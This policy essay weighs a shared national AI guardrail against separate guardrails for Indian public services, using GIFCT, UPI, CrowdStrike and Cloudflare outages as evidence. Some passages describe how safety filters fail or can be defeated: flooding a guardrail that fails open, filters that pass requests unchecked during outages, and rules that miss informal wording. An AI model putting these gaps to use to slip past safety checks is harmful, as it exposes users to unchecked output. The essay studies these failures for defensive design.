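Child abuse images are illegal and fairly easy to define. Terrorist content is less clearly illegal and harder to define, and in 2016 social media companies hesitated to build a shared database for it. An officer at one company predicted that governments "would all come knocking". But European legislators had threatened new laws after the attacks in Paris and Brussels, and by the end of that year the companies had announced the database. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body founded in 2017, runs it.

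Douek calls such arrangements content cartels, meaning platforms that act together to remove material or people without adequate oversight. She objects that outsiders cannot see or challenge what is in the database, and that cooperation makes a decision look more legitimate than it is. When every platform removes the same thing, the public may mistake a single decision for independent agreement. The largest companies also end up setting standards for small ones. Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised a similar objection: "I wouldn't want a central location where censorship decisions get made."

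GIFCT replies that it has no such power, because it does not dictate how members use the hashes and a match does not trigger automatic removal. Douek had anticipated this reply. Checking each match takes staff that most small companies don't have, so in practice they accept the larger companies' labels. The same could happen with a shared AI guardrail that returns only a score. An agency with no one to examine borderline cases would probably follow the default setting on what to block.

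The database has grown since Douek wrote. It held about 2.3 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct items at the end of 2024 (GIFCT, 2025) and about 2.4 million hashes in 2025 (GIFCT, 2026). GIFCT's membership rose from four founding companies to 33 platforms by the end of 2024, and GIFCT (2026) put it at 44 companies in November 2026. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists Anthropic among the companies that joined in 2025, but membership alone does not mean that Anthropic checks Claude's conversations against the database. At the end of 2024, only 24 services had connected to the database or were connecting.

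The range of banned material has widened too. The database began with images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. In 2019 GIFCT added footage filmed by attackers, and after a 2021 review it added manifestos and branded propaganda. It now also accepts material by type of behaviour. About 91 percent of hashes carry a behavioural label, and three quarters of those labels are for "glorification of terrorist acts", a category Douek had called notoriously vague. She had argued that each platform should publicly make and defend its own decisions about such material.

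The evidence on oversight is more mixed. GIFCT now publishes its criteria and a breakdown of its labels, and members can record whether they agree with a hash. At the end of 2024, only about 2 percent of hashes had any feedback of this kind, nearly all of it in agreement. That figure may understate the checking, because one item can have several hashes and the company that submitted it may already have reviewed it. GIFCT lists four reasons a member might remove a hash, and a complaint from an affected user is not among them. Douek had asked for a successful appeal on one platform to correct the shared database as well.

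Control has broadened a little. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube still sit on the board as founders, but the members now elect up to two more companies each year, with Discord and Twitch elected for 2026, according to GIFCT's *Governance*. Civil society and governments only advise. GIFCT's *News* page announced a new advisory council in November 2026. On the whole, this history supports the worry about a shared rulebook, because the rules expanded faster than outsiders' power to contest them.

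However, separate guardrails would not necessarily spread the power more widely. Taringa!, once Latin America's second-largest social platform, used a Google tool to detect "toxic" comments, and researchers worried that the tool treated marginalised groups unfairly. A ministry that buys a foreign company's classifier also adopts that company's idea of harm. Douek also suggests that an established joint process could help small platforms resist government pressure to remove speech, although this pressure is usually hidden and hard to study.

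Douek favours sharing where material is illegal and reasonably easy to define, and where most platforms could not build the detection tools themselves, but she opposes it where material is legal and people disagree about it. For a farm line, a check on jailbreaks or on official dose ranges is closer to the first case, while EkStep's rule that a crop assistant should offer no political opinions is closer to the second. If a grower asks why the government cut a fertiliser subsidy, someone has to decide whether the answer is political, and Douek's argument implies that one body should not decide that for every service in the country.

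### Who answers for a refusal

A shared decision can also leave nobody clearly responsible. Douek describes how Facebook, Twitter and Google removed networks of accounts spreading Chinese propaganda against the Hong Kong protests. Facebook said it had acted on a tip from Twitter. Google said its removals were consistent with what the other two had announced, but published no examples. Twitter's removals turned out to include innocent accounts, and because only Twitter had released its data, it took most of the criticism. If a shared guardrail blocked a farmer's subsidy claim, the department could blame the guardrail, and its operator could say it had only supplied a score.

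Sinha (2025), in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, argues that the Indian government's guidelines treat AI as an extension of its digital infrastructure, to be connected to Aadhaar, UPI and the document store DigiLocker, but are "conspicuously light on accountability and liability questions". The guidelines appear to recommend graded penalties while warning that accountability measures could stifle innovation. They also attribute many risks to weak enforcement of existing laws, but Sinha finds nothing substantial in them to improve enforcement.

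In the interview *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI*, Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami of the Indian non-profit IT for Change tell Saumya Kalia that citizens' rights and the state's duties are "weak and tenuous" in national AI policy. They consider one-time certification inadequate because harms often appear only after people start using a product. They also warn that once AI agents are common in banking and welfare, attackers could hold entire public systems under siege.

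They propose a general law applying fundamental rights to AI, further laws for each sector, and new bodies to enforce them. They do not ask for a separate guardrail in every service, and they say India has got the link between DPI and AI partly right. A shared guardrail that was continuously tested and subject to such a law might meet much of their criticism.

Ashish Bharadwaj and Nada Shawl, who support DPI, concentrate on data in *DPI for AI and AI for DPI* (Gateway House, 2026). India's Supreme Court requires any state intrusion on privacy to have a legal basis, a legitimate aim and a proportionate effect. Bharadwaj and Shawl argue that AI governance mechanisms may add to these limits but should not replace them. They also note that where consent is the legal basis for using personal data, Indian law ties it to a specified purpose. A shared guardrail would send questions from many services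 through one operator. If that operator kept a farmer's questions to retrain its classifier, it would probably be using them for a new purpose and need separate legal grounds.

Leaving guardrails to deployers has the advantage of giving the farmer one obvious body to complain to. The Indian critics have found a serious gap in the law, but separate guardrails would not settle who is liable, because a department that bought its classifier could still blame the vendor. Parliament could make the department answerable under either arrangement.

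### Deployers that cannot build their own

All five arguments assume that the deployer has an effective guardrail. The strongest objection is that many would have a poor one or none. Douek says YouTube spent over 100 million dollars on its system for detecting copyright violations. Fishman said that plenty of start-ups are "just trying to keep the lights on" and do not realise they need to deal with terrorist content.

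Douek's best example is JustPaste.it, a site for sharing text and images that a 26-year-old in Poland ran alone. Supporters of the Islamic State group began using it for propaganda, and he struggled to moderate posts in Arabic. He could have removed everything in Arabic, but that would have punished every innocent Arabic-speaking user. Joining GIFCT gave him a narrower way to find the propaganda. The shared tool protected more speech than he could have alone.

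The IWF's *Trustees’ Annual Report & Accounts* (2025) describes Image Intercept, a free service that gives the list of abuse image hashes to smaller companies and start-ups that lack the capacity for full membership. The IWF made the service a priority so that these companies could comply with Britain's Online Safety Act.

Evidence on AI guardrails themselves comes mainly from tests of products a small deployer could buy. Tan and colleagues' Tamil results suggest a clinic could buy a well-known product and still have very little protection. Most of the models in *TRACE* lean heavily towards either false refusals or missed harms.

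Neither comparison shows how many deployers run no guardrail, and the social platforms in Douek's account are not representative of clinics and farm cooperatives. Many small deployers would probably go without one because of the work involved, but any figure would be a guess. Free tools would reduce the number without forcing everyone's traffic through one service, but they still take time to set up. Douek notes that JustPaste.it found joining GIFCT time-consuming even with support.

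## The case for common standards with several operators

A small clinic or cooperative that uses free tools must still test its guardrail and keep it current. Under the middle position, organizations would share most of that work, but several operators would still run the guardrails. For the farm line, a national body would publish official dose ranges, test questions in each language and a format for reporting accidents. Maharashtra, the dairy cooperative and the central government would each run a guardrail or hire an operator to run one, and each would decide what to block.

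*Democratising AI* (Chandola and Sarma, 2026) argues that open, interoperable and decentralised AI infrastructure offers the public more than isolated proprietary systems can. This argument supports common standards with several operators in general, but it does not settle which parts of a safety system to share, and the answer differs from part to part.

### What to share

| Part | What sharing gains | What breaks if the shared version is faulty |
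|---|---|---|
| Risk definitions | Services use the same words for the same harms, so their results are comparable | Nobody measures a harm that is missing from the list |
| Test sets | Small deployers get local examples they could not collect themselves | Every product can pass with the same blind spot |
| Guard models | A clinic can download a detector and skip the training | Every copy makes the same mistakes, but each operator can replace its own |
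| Live blocking | One fix and one team on call cover every service | Requests stop, or go through unchecked, in every service at once |
| Logs | Investigators can follow an attack from one service to the next | One leak exposes what farmers, patients and borrowers asked |
| Incident reports | A health line learns from a farm line's accident | Missing or wrong reports send attention to the wrong risks |
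| Appeals | Users have one office to contact | A backlog or a bad ruling removes the remedy everywhere |

Live blocking differs from the rest because every request has to pass through it. Farmers would not notice if the server that stores the test questions went down for a day, but if a shared filter went down, every line would have to either block all requests or let them through unchecked. The middle camp would therefore have several operators run the blocking, even if they all used the same tests.

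Services can share definitions without committing to the same responses. A clinic and a school, for example, can both label a question "self-harm" and respond to it differently. The danger is that the shared list may omit a risk. Aggarwal and colleagues' database of Indian AI risks leaves out breakdowns of physical infrastructure, so a country that used it as its only list would have no category for them.

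Logs and appeals are also outside the path of a request, but there are other reasons for each operator to keep its own. Logs contain people's questions, and pooling them raises the problem of using personal data for a new purpose. Operators can share counts and anonymised cases instead. On appeals, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* recommends that each organisation deploying AI run its own multilingual complaints channel, separate from any national record of incidents. This separation seems right, because an incident record works best if organisations can report their mistakes without fear of a penalty, while a farmer with a rejected claim needs someone who can reverse the decision.

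### A bad filter and a bad test set

Suppose the operator of a shared filter adds *bish* to its list of threats by mistake. The next grower who says the word is refused, whichever line they call. Now suppose a shared test set mistakenly labels harmless questions containing *bish* as dangerous. The error affects callers only when an operator uses the test set to choose a product, retrain a classifier or move a threshold. Operators will do this at different times, and any of them may spot the bad label first.

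The slower damage can also be harder to see, because a gap in a test set produces good scores, while an outage sets off alarms. Reza and colleagues' rule for formal wording missed nearly every risky request phrased in other ways that farmers might use. Suppose a national test set contained only formal questions, and a rule like that caught 95 percent of them. If 30 percent of the risky questions on real calls used other wordings, the rule would catch about 67 percent overall (0.7 × 95 percent, plus almost nothing from the rest). Every farm line would still report 95 percent, so even if three lines had bought three different guardrails, the test would give none of them a reason to look further.

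Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI incident reporting into telecommunications law and policy*, warn that such flaws in a telephone network's AI system could be "invisible to the operator's standard testing procedures". They add that past investment has given some areas better networks and different usage data, which can skew what a model learns. A test set drawn from the same records would probably be skewed in the same way. The obvious precaution is for each operator to keep a second set of test questions from its own callers and add the failures it finds to the shared set.

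India does not yet face this problem with a test set of its own. The guidelines committee recommended standardised "evaluation datasets" for checking fairness in Indian conditions. In October 2026, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said the country had yet to produce "a single AI safety benchmark" (Business Standard, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*, 2026). If he is right, Indian deployers that test at all mostly rely on foreign benchmarks, which are also shared test sets, and many of which were written for English speakers.

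### India's federated incident database

The guidelines committee's most detailed plan for sharing covers incident reports. The committee proposes a national database that can query and collect data from smaller local ones, run by sector regulators or other authorised bodies. The local databases would all follow a standard schema, a fixed set of fields for describing an incident. The committee wants to protect reporters' confidentiality and let organisations report without the threat of penalties.

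Suppose a farm advice line tells a grower to use ten times the right dose because its speech software missed a decimal point, and a month later a clinic's AI assistant makes the same mistake with a medicine. The two services have different regulators, but if both record the cause in the same field of their incident records, someone at the national level can see that the speech software is at fault. If the national database goes down, the local databases still have their records and both services keep running.

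Agarwal and Nene (2026), in *A Federated Architecture for Sector-Led AI Governance*, prefer separate sector databases to one central database because general-purpose incident databases fill up with cases about self-driving cars and social media, while telecoms and energy remain badly underreported. They suggest that the Reserve Bank of India could host the financial records, a telecoms body the telecoms records, and the government's AI Safety Institute a general collection. The institute would also combine anonymised data from all of them. Reporting would be compulsory for serious incidents in core networks and voluntary for minor ones. This is slightly at odds with the committee's promise of no penalties, since a duty to report needs some consequence for not reporting.

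*AI Incident Reporting*, a proposal from the CeRAI centre at IIT Madras, would put an independent ombudsman in charge of a federated database. This would help where a ministry both promotes an AI service and keeps the record of its failures.

The schema is the most advanced part of the plan. It grew out of Agarwal and Nene's *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), which adds fields that existing databases lack, such as incident severity. In April 2026 the Department of Telecommunications (2026), where Agarwal works, notified a standard on the same subject under the Telecommunications Act. The notice makes the format official but does not require anyone to report incidents. In June the department submitted a related proposal for cable networks to the International Telecommunication Union. Other groups want their own formats, including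 a coalition of 120 organisations concerned with AI agents, according to TeckNexus' *A Coalition of 120 Organisations Wants a Standard Way*. If these formats are incompatible, they would defeat the purpose of a common standard.

The national database does not appear to be running yet, and the committee had listed it as a medium-term goal. The status of the AI Safety Institute is also unclear. The guidelines describe it as already set up, but according to Business Standard, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer still spoke of its formal constitution as a future step in October 2026. The rules may also change. In July the electronics ministry's top official said the government would start drafting AI regulation, according to Nadkarni in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

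### The Universal DPI Safeguards Framework

The United Nations has produced a common standard for DPI as a whole, the Universal DPI Safeguards Framework. The UN technology envoy's office and the UN Development Programme began work on it in 2023 and published version 1.0 in September 2024. The *Universal DPI Safeguards Hub* sets out 13 risks, 18 principles and about 300 recommendations. The recommendations are sorted by who should act (governments, regulators, technology providers, donors or advocates) and by stage, from the first idea for a system to its maintenance.

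Some of the recommendations would apply directly to a shared guardrail. One is to compare a proposed system with other policy options before building it, so a government would have to consider separate guardrails first. Others are to document every component of the architecture and to encourage lawsuits on behalf of marginalised people whom a system has failed.

The UN does not operate any of these systems, so a mistake in the framework would never block a payment or a farmer's call. However, designers in many countries could overlook a risk missing from its list. The framework's weakness is that a government can endorse it and change very little.

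Taneja, Stabilito and Illavarasan (2026) report that a 2025 revision of the framework took in advice on AI, cybersecurity and children's rights, and that in September 2025 the initiative launched an "Accelerator" that offers countries training and technical help. They also link the framework to the Digital Public Goods Standard, which open-source products must meet to be recognized as digital public goods. Applicants with AI systems must now disclose where the training data came from, show that developers tested the systems on diverse groups of people, and give users a way to report problems.

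The shared rules have some force because a product can fail to qualify. The evidence that the UN framework changes practice is weaker. Taneja and colleagues point to Mojaloop, an open-source payments platform, and MOSIP, an identity platform used in more than ten countries, but the accounts of how they comply are self-reported. Taneja and colleagues also work for the organisations that run the standard and the framework.

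### Guard models and tools that deployers run themselves

An operator can already download a guard model, such as Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma or the "lite" version of LionGuard, and run it on its own servers. An operator with its own copy can keep the old version if an update performs worse on Tamil, and can change the threshold without asking anyone. But it also has to fix any problems with its copy itself, at any hour.

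The deployer also needs software that applies rules to the model's scores and sends doubtful cases to a person. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, builds such software and gives it away. Khan (2025) notes in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* that each platform still makes its own policy decisions.

ROOST (2025) announced its two main tools, Osprey and Coop, in July 2025. Osprey, which the social network Bluesky uses, applies rules automatically and helps staff investigate suspicious activity. Coop, which ROOST presents as a tool for small teams, gives human reviewers a queue of cases and can match images against lists of known abuse material. ROOST released Osprey's code in late 2025 and an early version of Coop in February 2026. It has since released *Coop 1.0*, which it considers ready for live services.

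ROOST's plan for 2026 includes a "shadow mode" that would directly address the *bish* mistake by letting an operator test a rule before putting it into production. The operator of a farm line could see which calls a new rule would have blocked while callers still got their answers.

ROOST built these tools for social platforms, and only some of their features would suit a farm line. A rule engine and a review queue should transfer fairly well. Image matching is much less useful on a phone call, and a reviewer who takes an hour to clear a case is too slow for a grower waiting on the phone.

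### Cost, quality and responsibility

Five operators need five sets of servers and five teams on call, and open-source software does not remove that expense. Red Hat's *Introducing Asago* says that many mature open projects exist for guardrails and testing, but that large organisations face further problems when they deploy a new AI system. Red Hat sells to such organisations, so it has an interest in saying this, but JustPaste.it's slow start with GIFCT suggests the point is fair.

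Supporters can reply that deployers could share operators, with a handful serving hundreds of clinics and cooperatives. The guidelines committee also proposes tax rebates on certified AI products for small businesses, subsidised computing power and ready-made starter packs for industries such as textiles and food processing. It does not mention guardrails in these packs, but adding a tested guardrail with sensible default settings would cost little.

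Quality would vary as well. Agarwal and Nene accept that their federated plan could make coordination worse unless regulators and standards bodies have enough technical and administrative capacity. A common minimum test would help if someone could enforce it. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the company AiEnsured says that industry bodies can agree on benchmarks but cannot provide independent accountability. For high-risk AI, he wants a regulator that can demand tests, investigate incidents and delay a release. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, would keep rules for models voluntary for now but make rules for deployment binding in areas such as credit, hiring and public services. His proposal fits the middle position better because it holds each service to a standard without choosing its guardrail.

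Adding operators also increases the number of parties who could be blamed for a failure, which could now include the department, the operator, the model's developer and whoever wrote the test set. Since February 2025, India's securities regulator has made the firms it regulates fully responsible for the AI tools they use, whether they designed or acquired them, and liable to investors for the consequences of relying on the output, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). The rule does not cover ministries or farm lines, but it shows that the law can hold one body responsible however many suppliers are involved.

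Several operators may also depend on one vendor. They could have separate contracts and staff and still send every request to the same company's model. The guidelines committee lists market concentration among the systemic risks of AI. Regulators could require operators to disclose the models they use, and incident reports could record the supplier. A ministry would then know whether its main guardrail and its backup share a model. The ministry would still need a second product that works, and there may not be one for some of India's smaller languages.

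## Outages: does one failure stop every service?

A ministry with guardrails from two suppliers can switch when one breaks, but it could not do so with a single national guardrail unless the operator kept a spare. Outages in India's payment system and South Korea's government data centre show what can happen when a shared system stops. Two security companies have also explained in detail how their own protective software took customers offline.

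### How a UPI payment travels

When a customer pays a shopkeeper by UPI, her app connects to the system through one bank and the shopkeeper's app through another. Her own bank takes the money from her account, and his own bank adds it to his. NPCI passes messages among all of them. A typical payment takes ten "hops", according to Business Standard's *UPI outages* (2025), and the banks report its status at set points.

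A fault at one bank mostly affects that bank's customers, while a fault at NPCI can affect everyone. In Angel One's *UPI Outages Explained*, Srikanth Lakshmanan of the Cashless Consumer project calls NPCI a single point of failure. NPCI encrypts the customer's PIN and forwards the payment details to her bank, so when NPCI is down "there's no way your bank would get your PIN".

UPI failed three times in under three weeks in the spring of 2025. On 26 March, fluctuations in telecom networks left people across India unable to make UPI payments for over an hour, sources told Rediff (2025). On 2 April, a fault in a wide-area network caused a second outage. One source said the share of payments that went through fell to 50–60 percent.

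The third outage, on 12 April, lasted longest, and NPCI blamed banks for it. A bank that is unsure whether a payment succeeded can send NPCI a "Check Transaction" request. Outlook Money's *UPI Outage Attributed To Surge In API Calls From Banks, Says NPCI* reports NPCI's explanation that some banks were sending these requests repeatedly without waiting for a reply, and were also checking payments from previous days. The requests clogged the system from 11:40 in the morning until 4:40 in the afternoon. About half of payments succeeded for nearly two hours, and about 80 percent for the next three. NPCI applied a temporary fix at 4:15 and ordered the banks to stop using the request.

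UPI runs at three sites at once so that two can carry on if the third breaks. That protects against broken machines, but it did not help when the whole system received more requests than it could process.

Limits on status checks may already have existed, but an unnamed participant told Business Standard that nobody enforced any because the system "works with trusted partners". Later that month, NPCI told banks to wait 90 seconds before the first check and to send at most three within two hours, according to Free Press Journal's *NPCI Asks Banks To Monitor API Requests Sent To UPI*. Eastern Mirror reports that the wait would fall to 45 to 60 seconds once NPCI had changed its timers.

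A shared guardrail could fail in the same way without any attack. Suppose 100 services each wait two seconds for a verdict and then resend the request up to three times. If the guardrail takes longer than two seconds to respond, its load can quadruple when it is already slow. The operator would need to cap each service's requests in the operator's own software rather than rely on services to limit themselves, since UPI's partners were presumably honest and still overloaded it.

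### What counts as downtime

NPCI reported monthly uptime below 100 percent for UPI in only three of the 68 months from January 2020 to August 2025: January 2022, March 2025 and April 2025. The disruptions listed for those months total 582 minutes. Even if we count every partial disruption as a complete stop, UPI was available about 99.98 percent of the time over the full period, which is very good for a system of its size.

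NPCI's record somewhat understates the disruption, though. For April 2025 it lists 120 minutes at a 50 percent success rate and 180 minutes at 80 percent, which matches the two phases of the 12 April outage. Its uptime figure of 99.72 percent counts only the first 120 minutes as downtime. Counting all 300 would give 99.31 percent. No entry matches the outage of 2 April.

NPCI's uptime record also seems to leave out failures that it attributes to banks. StartupTalky's *NPCI Blames Partner Bank Glitches for UPI Outage Affecting Millions* reports that NPCI attributed the widespread outage of 7 August 2025 to internal problems at a few partner banks. NPCI's record for that month shows 100 percent uptime. Kawale's *UPI outage hits transactions as year-end rush strains bank servers* reports that NPCI attributed another outage to high volumes and year-end settlement at banks. These explanations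 may well be right, but customers at the till still can't pay. The operator of a shared guardrail could likewise report perfect uptime while the connections to it were failing.

The 12 April outage blocked as many payments as a complete stop of 96 minutes would have (half of 120 plus a fifth of 180). UPI handled 802 million payments a day in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *UPI usage holds steady in September despite backlash over new MDR norms* (2026). At that volume, the same failure would block about 53 million payments, assuming they were spread evenly over the day.

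On 10 February 2026, people could not pay through Google Pay, PhonePe or Paytm, and one user complained of having tried three banks, according to Lokmat Times' *UPI Down*. That suggests a fault in something the apps shared. The trouble on 1 April was concentrated at the State Bank of India, which drew over 500 complaints, compared with about 40 for UCO Bank, according to IANS's *UPI outage*. The State Bank's UPI service faltered again on 6 September, according to a bank notice carried in Moneycontrol Hindi's *SBI Service Down* (2026). Star of Mysore's *Server glitch hits UPI transactions* (2026) reported that a server problem on 30 November disrupted UPI payments and cash machines in the city of Mysuru.

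Complaint counts are weak evidence of where a fault lies, but the State Bank's troubles illustrate the main appeal of having several operators, since customers of most other banks could presumably still pay.

### The Daejeon fire

UPI recovered within hours partly because nobody had to replace large numbers of machines. South Korea's government faced that problem after a battery fire on 26 September 2025 at the Daejeon headquarters of the National Information Resources Service, which hosts computer systems for many ministries. The fire directly damaged 96 systems, and staff shut down another 551 as a precaution, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway*. The government later raised the total from 647 to 709, according to the newspaper's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. For every system the fire damaged, at least five others stopped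 because they were in the same place.

The fire took down government email, the online post office, complaints services and the national emergency line, 119, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way*. Lee (2025) reports in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* that the government at first expected to need up to a month to restore the 96 damaged systems. By 9 October it had restored 27.2 percent of all 709 affected systems. By 24 October, four weeks after the fire, it had restored 481, or 67.8 percent, but six of the 40 most important systems were still down, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Restoration Rate of Government Network Systems Reaches 67.8%*.

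Tom's Hardware reports that 95 of the 96 damaged systems had backups, while The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that none of the 96 had disaster recovery in place. A backup is a copy of the data, while disaster recovery here means a second set of servers ready to take over. With only a backup, staff must find machines and rebuild the service before they can load the data. G-Drive, where officials stored their working files, was the one system without a backup. It lost 858 terabytes, roughly eight years' worth of files.

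A guardrail would be much easier to rebuild than a ministry's records. LionGuard 2's classifier is only 3.2 megabytes, so an operator with spare machines elsewhere could probably start another copy within hours. A well-prepared guardrail would therefore be down for less time than the services in Daejeon were. Separate guardrails would not by themselves prevent a shared outage, because if 100 ministries had each run their own in the Daejeon data centre, all 100 would have failed.

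### When the protection causes the outage

The closest comparisons with an AI guardrail come from security software, because the part that failed was itself a check for harmful activity.

CrowdStrike sells a program called the Falcon sensor that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. On Windows it runs deep inside the operating system, so a serious error in the sensor can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 the company sent out new detection rules, and Windows computers that received them began to crash. It withdrew the rules at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Mac and Linux machines were unaffected, as were Windows machines that were offline during those 78 minutes.

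CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the template for the new rules, which had 21 fields, and the sensor, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every earlier rule accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read a value for it. One of the July rules required a specific value in that field. The sensor tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

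CrowdStrike had tested the template, but its 12 automated test cases also accepted anything in the 21st field. The program that validated new rules assumed the sensor would supply 21 values. Four earlier releases had worked, which made the company overconfident. A guardrail tested only on formal wording would have the same kind of gap.

Withdrawing the rules did not repair machines that had already crashed. About 99 percent of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash. Before the crash, CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it did not do the same for detection rules. Afterward, it began releasing those in stages too and gave customers more control over when they arrive.

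Cloudflare's failure involved a machine learning classifier. The company carries traffic for other organisations' websites, and its Bot Management model scores each request on how likely it is to come from a program. Website owners can use the score to block visitors. The model reads a list of traits, or features, that Cloudflare refreshes every few minutes to keep up with new bots. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the list with duplicates (Cloudflare, 2025). The software normally used about 60 features and could handle no more than 200. The new list exceeded that limit, and Cloudflare's system sent it to every machine in the network.

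The effect depended on which version of Cloudflare's traffic software a customer had. On the newer version, the bot check crashed and visitors got an error page, so the check failed closed. On the older version, pages kept loading but every request received a bot score of zero, so websites with rules against bots blocked large numbers of real people. Customers on the older version who did not use the scores noticed nothing. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the trouble began, and all systems had recovered by 17:06.

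On the older software, the check kept running but gave wrong answers, a failure that neither "fail closed" nor "fail open" describes. A national guardrail that scored every question as dangerous would still respond promptly, so an alarm triggered only by crashes would not go off. The operator would also need to send known harmless questions through the guardrail every few minutes and check that they passed.

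Two complications slowed the repair. Cloudflare was part-way through updating its database, which sometimes produced good lists and sometimes bad ones, so the network recovered and then failed again. Engineers at first suspected an attack. Many customers also could not log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on Turnstile, another Cloudflare check that had gone down. The operator of a shared guardrail would have to make sure that people can repair the guardrail without using it.

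On 5 December Cloudflare failed again while trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. Engineers switched off an internal testing tool they did not need, and the new setting reached every server within seconds. This triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, causing errors on websites that accounted for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic. The outage lasted 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare (2025).

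Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) attributes both outages to sending settings changes everywhere at once, rather than in stages as the company did with new software. Cloudflare says it has since built a system called Snapstone, which by default rolls out settings changes gradually, watches for problems and automatically reverses bad changes.

The operator of a shared guardrail could slow its updates in the same way. Suppose it sends each update to five of 100 services and waits an hour before sending it to the rest. A bad update then disrupts five services, while an urgent fix reaches the other 95 an hour late. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are useful but "rarely necessary", which is probably true of guardrails too.

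### AI safety filters that failed

AI filters have outages too. On 23 April 2026, OpenAI's Moderation API returned errors or timed out for 1.3 hours, according to IsDown's *Elevated error rates and latency for Moderation API* (2026). OpenAI fixed it by adding capacity. A disruption in November 2025 lasted about 36 hours, though OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) classes it as a partial outage, so many requests probably still worked. Each developer's software would have determined whether messages waited for a check or went through unchecked.

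Some suppliers decide for the developer whether requests still go through when the filter fails. A version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* guide from about 2024 says that if the filter is down or too slow, "your request will still complete without content filtering". The response includes an error message, so a developer's software can detect the missing check and withhold the answer. A clinic whose software ignored the message would pass on unchecked answers without knowing it. Microsoft may have changed this behaviour since.

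A filter can also misfire while it is running. In June 2026 Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that the safety classifier on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was flagging the start of nearly every session on his account. In one, he had typed only "hello", according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'*. Other customers filed similar complaints. Anthropic acknowledged that it had set the safeguards too strictly, Silicon Canals reports. The error disrupted Famulare's work less than a refusal would have, because the system switched him to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

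### Failing closed or failing open

If a national guardrail failed, it would either block every service at once (failing closed) or leave them all unchecked (failing open). Cloudflare now plans to fail open in most cases. When a settings file is corrupt, its software will go back to a known good version or let traffic through without a bot score. That is sensible for bot scores, since a website can usually survive a few hours of unwanted bots, but it would be riskier for an assistant that gives doses of medicine.

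Suppose services ask the guardrail to check 100,000 questions an hour, of which one in a thousand is harmful. In an hour's outage, failing closed leaves 99,900 harmless questions unanswered in order to stop 100 harmful ones. Failing closed is therefore better only if one harmful question getting through does more damage than 999 harmless questions going unanswered. That is almost certainly not the case for a line that gives crop prices, but it might be for one that discusses overdoses.

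If the model itself refused 80 of the 100 harmful questions, the threshold would rise to 4,995 unanswered questions for each of the 20 harmful ones that got through. If attackers learned of the outage and raised the harmful share to one in fifty, the threshold without the model's own refusals would fall to 49.

This second effect makes failing open more dangerous for a shared guardrail than for separate ones. Few people would notice that one dairy cooperative's filter was down, but a national failure would be on social media within minutes, as UPI's failures are. Attackers who knew that the guardrail failed open under heavy load could also flood it to switch off the protection for every service at once.

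If each kind of request had its own setting, the price line could fail open, while the medical line could fail closed and give callers a nurse's number. Subsidy claims could wait in a queue until the guardrail returned, as long as the department extended any deadlines. The operator could send callers with general questions to a more limited assistant. Anthropic already does something similar, sending most requests that its classifiers flag to a less capable model.

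The operator could also let deployers make these choices, as Cloudflare expects to do for its customers in some services. It would still need a sensible default for each type of request in case a deployer never chooses.

### The average and the worst case

Whether sharing makes outages better or worse depends on what we measure. Suppose 100 services could either share one professionally run guardrail that works 99.9 percent of the time or each run their own at 99.5 percent. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

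hours down per service = 8,760 × (1 − availability)

The table assumes that the separate guardrails fail independently of one another.

| Per year | One shared guardrail | 100 separate guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Hours down for each service | 8.8 | 43.8 |
| Service-hours lost in total | 876 | 4,380 |
| Share of the year with at least one service down | 0.1 percent | 39 percent |
| Hours with five or more services down together | 8.8 | 1.4 |
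| Hours with all 100 down together | 8.8 | Practically none |

Sharing guardrails cuts the total loss by four fifths, so the average farmer or patient is better off. But in the worst case, everyone loses service at the same time for nearly nine hours a year, which would almost never happen with separate guardrails.

The difference in average downtime depends on the gap between 99.9 and 99.5 percent, which are both invented figures. If small deployers could also reach 99.9 percent, perhaps by renting a good product, both arrangements would lose 876 service-hours and sharing would not improve uptime. UPI's record suggests that a central operator can do better than 99.9 percent. The 99.5 percent figure for small deployers is also plausible. A deployer that used OpenAI's Moderation API and treated the whole 36-hour disruption as downtime would have had, in one weekend, most of the 43.8 hours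 of downtime that 99.5 percent uptime allows in a year.

If a shared guardrail failed for four weeks, as many of the Daejeon systems did, 100 services would lose 67,200 service-hours. In a normal year, the shared guardrail loses 3,504 fewer service-hours than separate guardrails do (876 instead of 4,380). One such disaster every 19 years would therefore cancel its advantage, assuming the separate guardrails kept running. An operator that kept a working copy in another city would mostly avoid this risk.

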